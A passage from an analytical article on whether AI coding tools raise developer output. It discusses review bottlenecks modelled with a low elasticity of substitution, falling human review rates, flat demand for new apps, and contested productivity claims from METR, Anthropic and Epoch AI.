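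Some companies, including Anthropic and Google, also publish their own figures for the share of their new code that AI writes, which outsiders can't check. Even an accurate share is a poor measure of output. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-authored pull requests reached about 90% of the total. If people had kept writing as many as before, a 90% share would mean ten times the output, but output per developer only doubled.

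### Review, release and demand

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by treating each stage as a combination of earlier output and human effort. Their estimates imply an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that a team can't easily make up for scarce reviewing time by producing more code. The consequence is easiest to see in a simplified version with equal weights for both inputs. If X is the amount of code and H is human effort, both starting at 1, the stage produces

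Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. If AI multiplies X by 2.8 and H stays at 1, Y rises to only 1.24. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise Y to just 1.26, the cube root of 2. More human effort, or AI that takes over part of the reviewing, would raise that limit.

At the company with the doubling target, total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

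| Share of pull requests | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI | 19% | 84% |

AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merging, even after adjusting for size. The company kept up by moving review to AI. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes didn't rise, but this measure would miss gradual damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain.

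Some projects don't insist on review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source pull requests people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review. Contributors who owned little of the code got approval faster than core members, although the code's owners presumably know its unwritten rules best. Review limits output only where a team requires it, and a team can relax that requirement at some risk to quality.

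Limited demand is a harder constraint to relax. Demirer and colleagues counted new applications in the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number had grown since mid-2025 in all of them except SourceForge, where it changed little. Total use of new applications in their first three months did not increase in any of the four, and more of them failed to find even a modest audience. The extra applications may be poor, or users may need more time to discover them. The data don't show which is true, and they exclude software that companies write for internal use.

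Missing context therefore explains much of the weak link in 2024 and 2025, when models often broke unwritten rules that experienced developers knew. It explains less of the gap in 2026, because agents can now read a project's files, run its tests and produce many pull requests. Reviewing, releasing and finding users therefore account for more of the remaining gap.

### The case that the impact is arriving

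The opposing view is that contest results were an early sign of a real change and forecasters were slow to react. o3's rating came out in December 2024, and about 16 months later developers at one company were merging twice as many pull requests as before. METR's original group took 19% longer with AI in early 2025 and an estimated 18% less time in the later trial. Forecasters had also underestimated AI companies' 2025 revenue by almost half.

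The largest claims come from AI companies. Anthropic says that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, though some of his METR colleagues disagree. His estimate depends heavily on the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. In Demirer and colleagues' data, 17 times as many lines of code came with only 1.3 times as many releases.

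Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each change merged into OpenAI's public repository for Codex, its coding agent. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor merged work estimated to take more than 24 hours. That suggests a real gain for some people, although the estimates come from AI models and the engineers build the tool they use.

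This evidence makes it hard to argue that AI has had little effect on how developers work. It also suggests that forecasts lagged, especially those that relied on the slowdown in METR's first trial. But it doesn't show that Codeforces ratings were the signal forecasters missed. He and colleagues could not separate the effect of better models from that of growing use, and a fictitious model release they placed in August 2025 appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

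The company's developers mostly used Cursor and then Claude Code. In mid-2025, Anthropic's models had much lower contest ratings than OpenAI's o4-mini, so contest rankings at the time were a poor guide to which tools would raise output.
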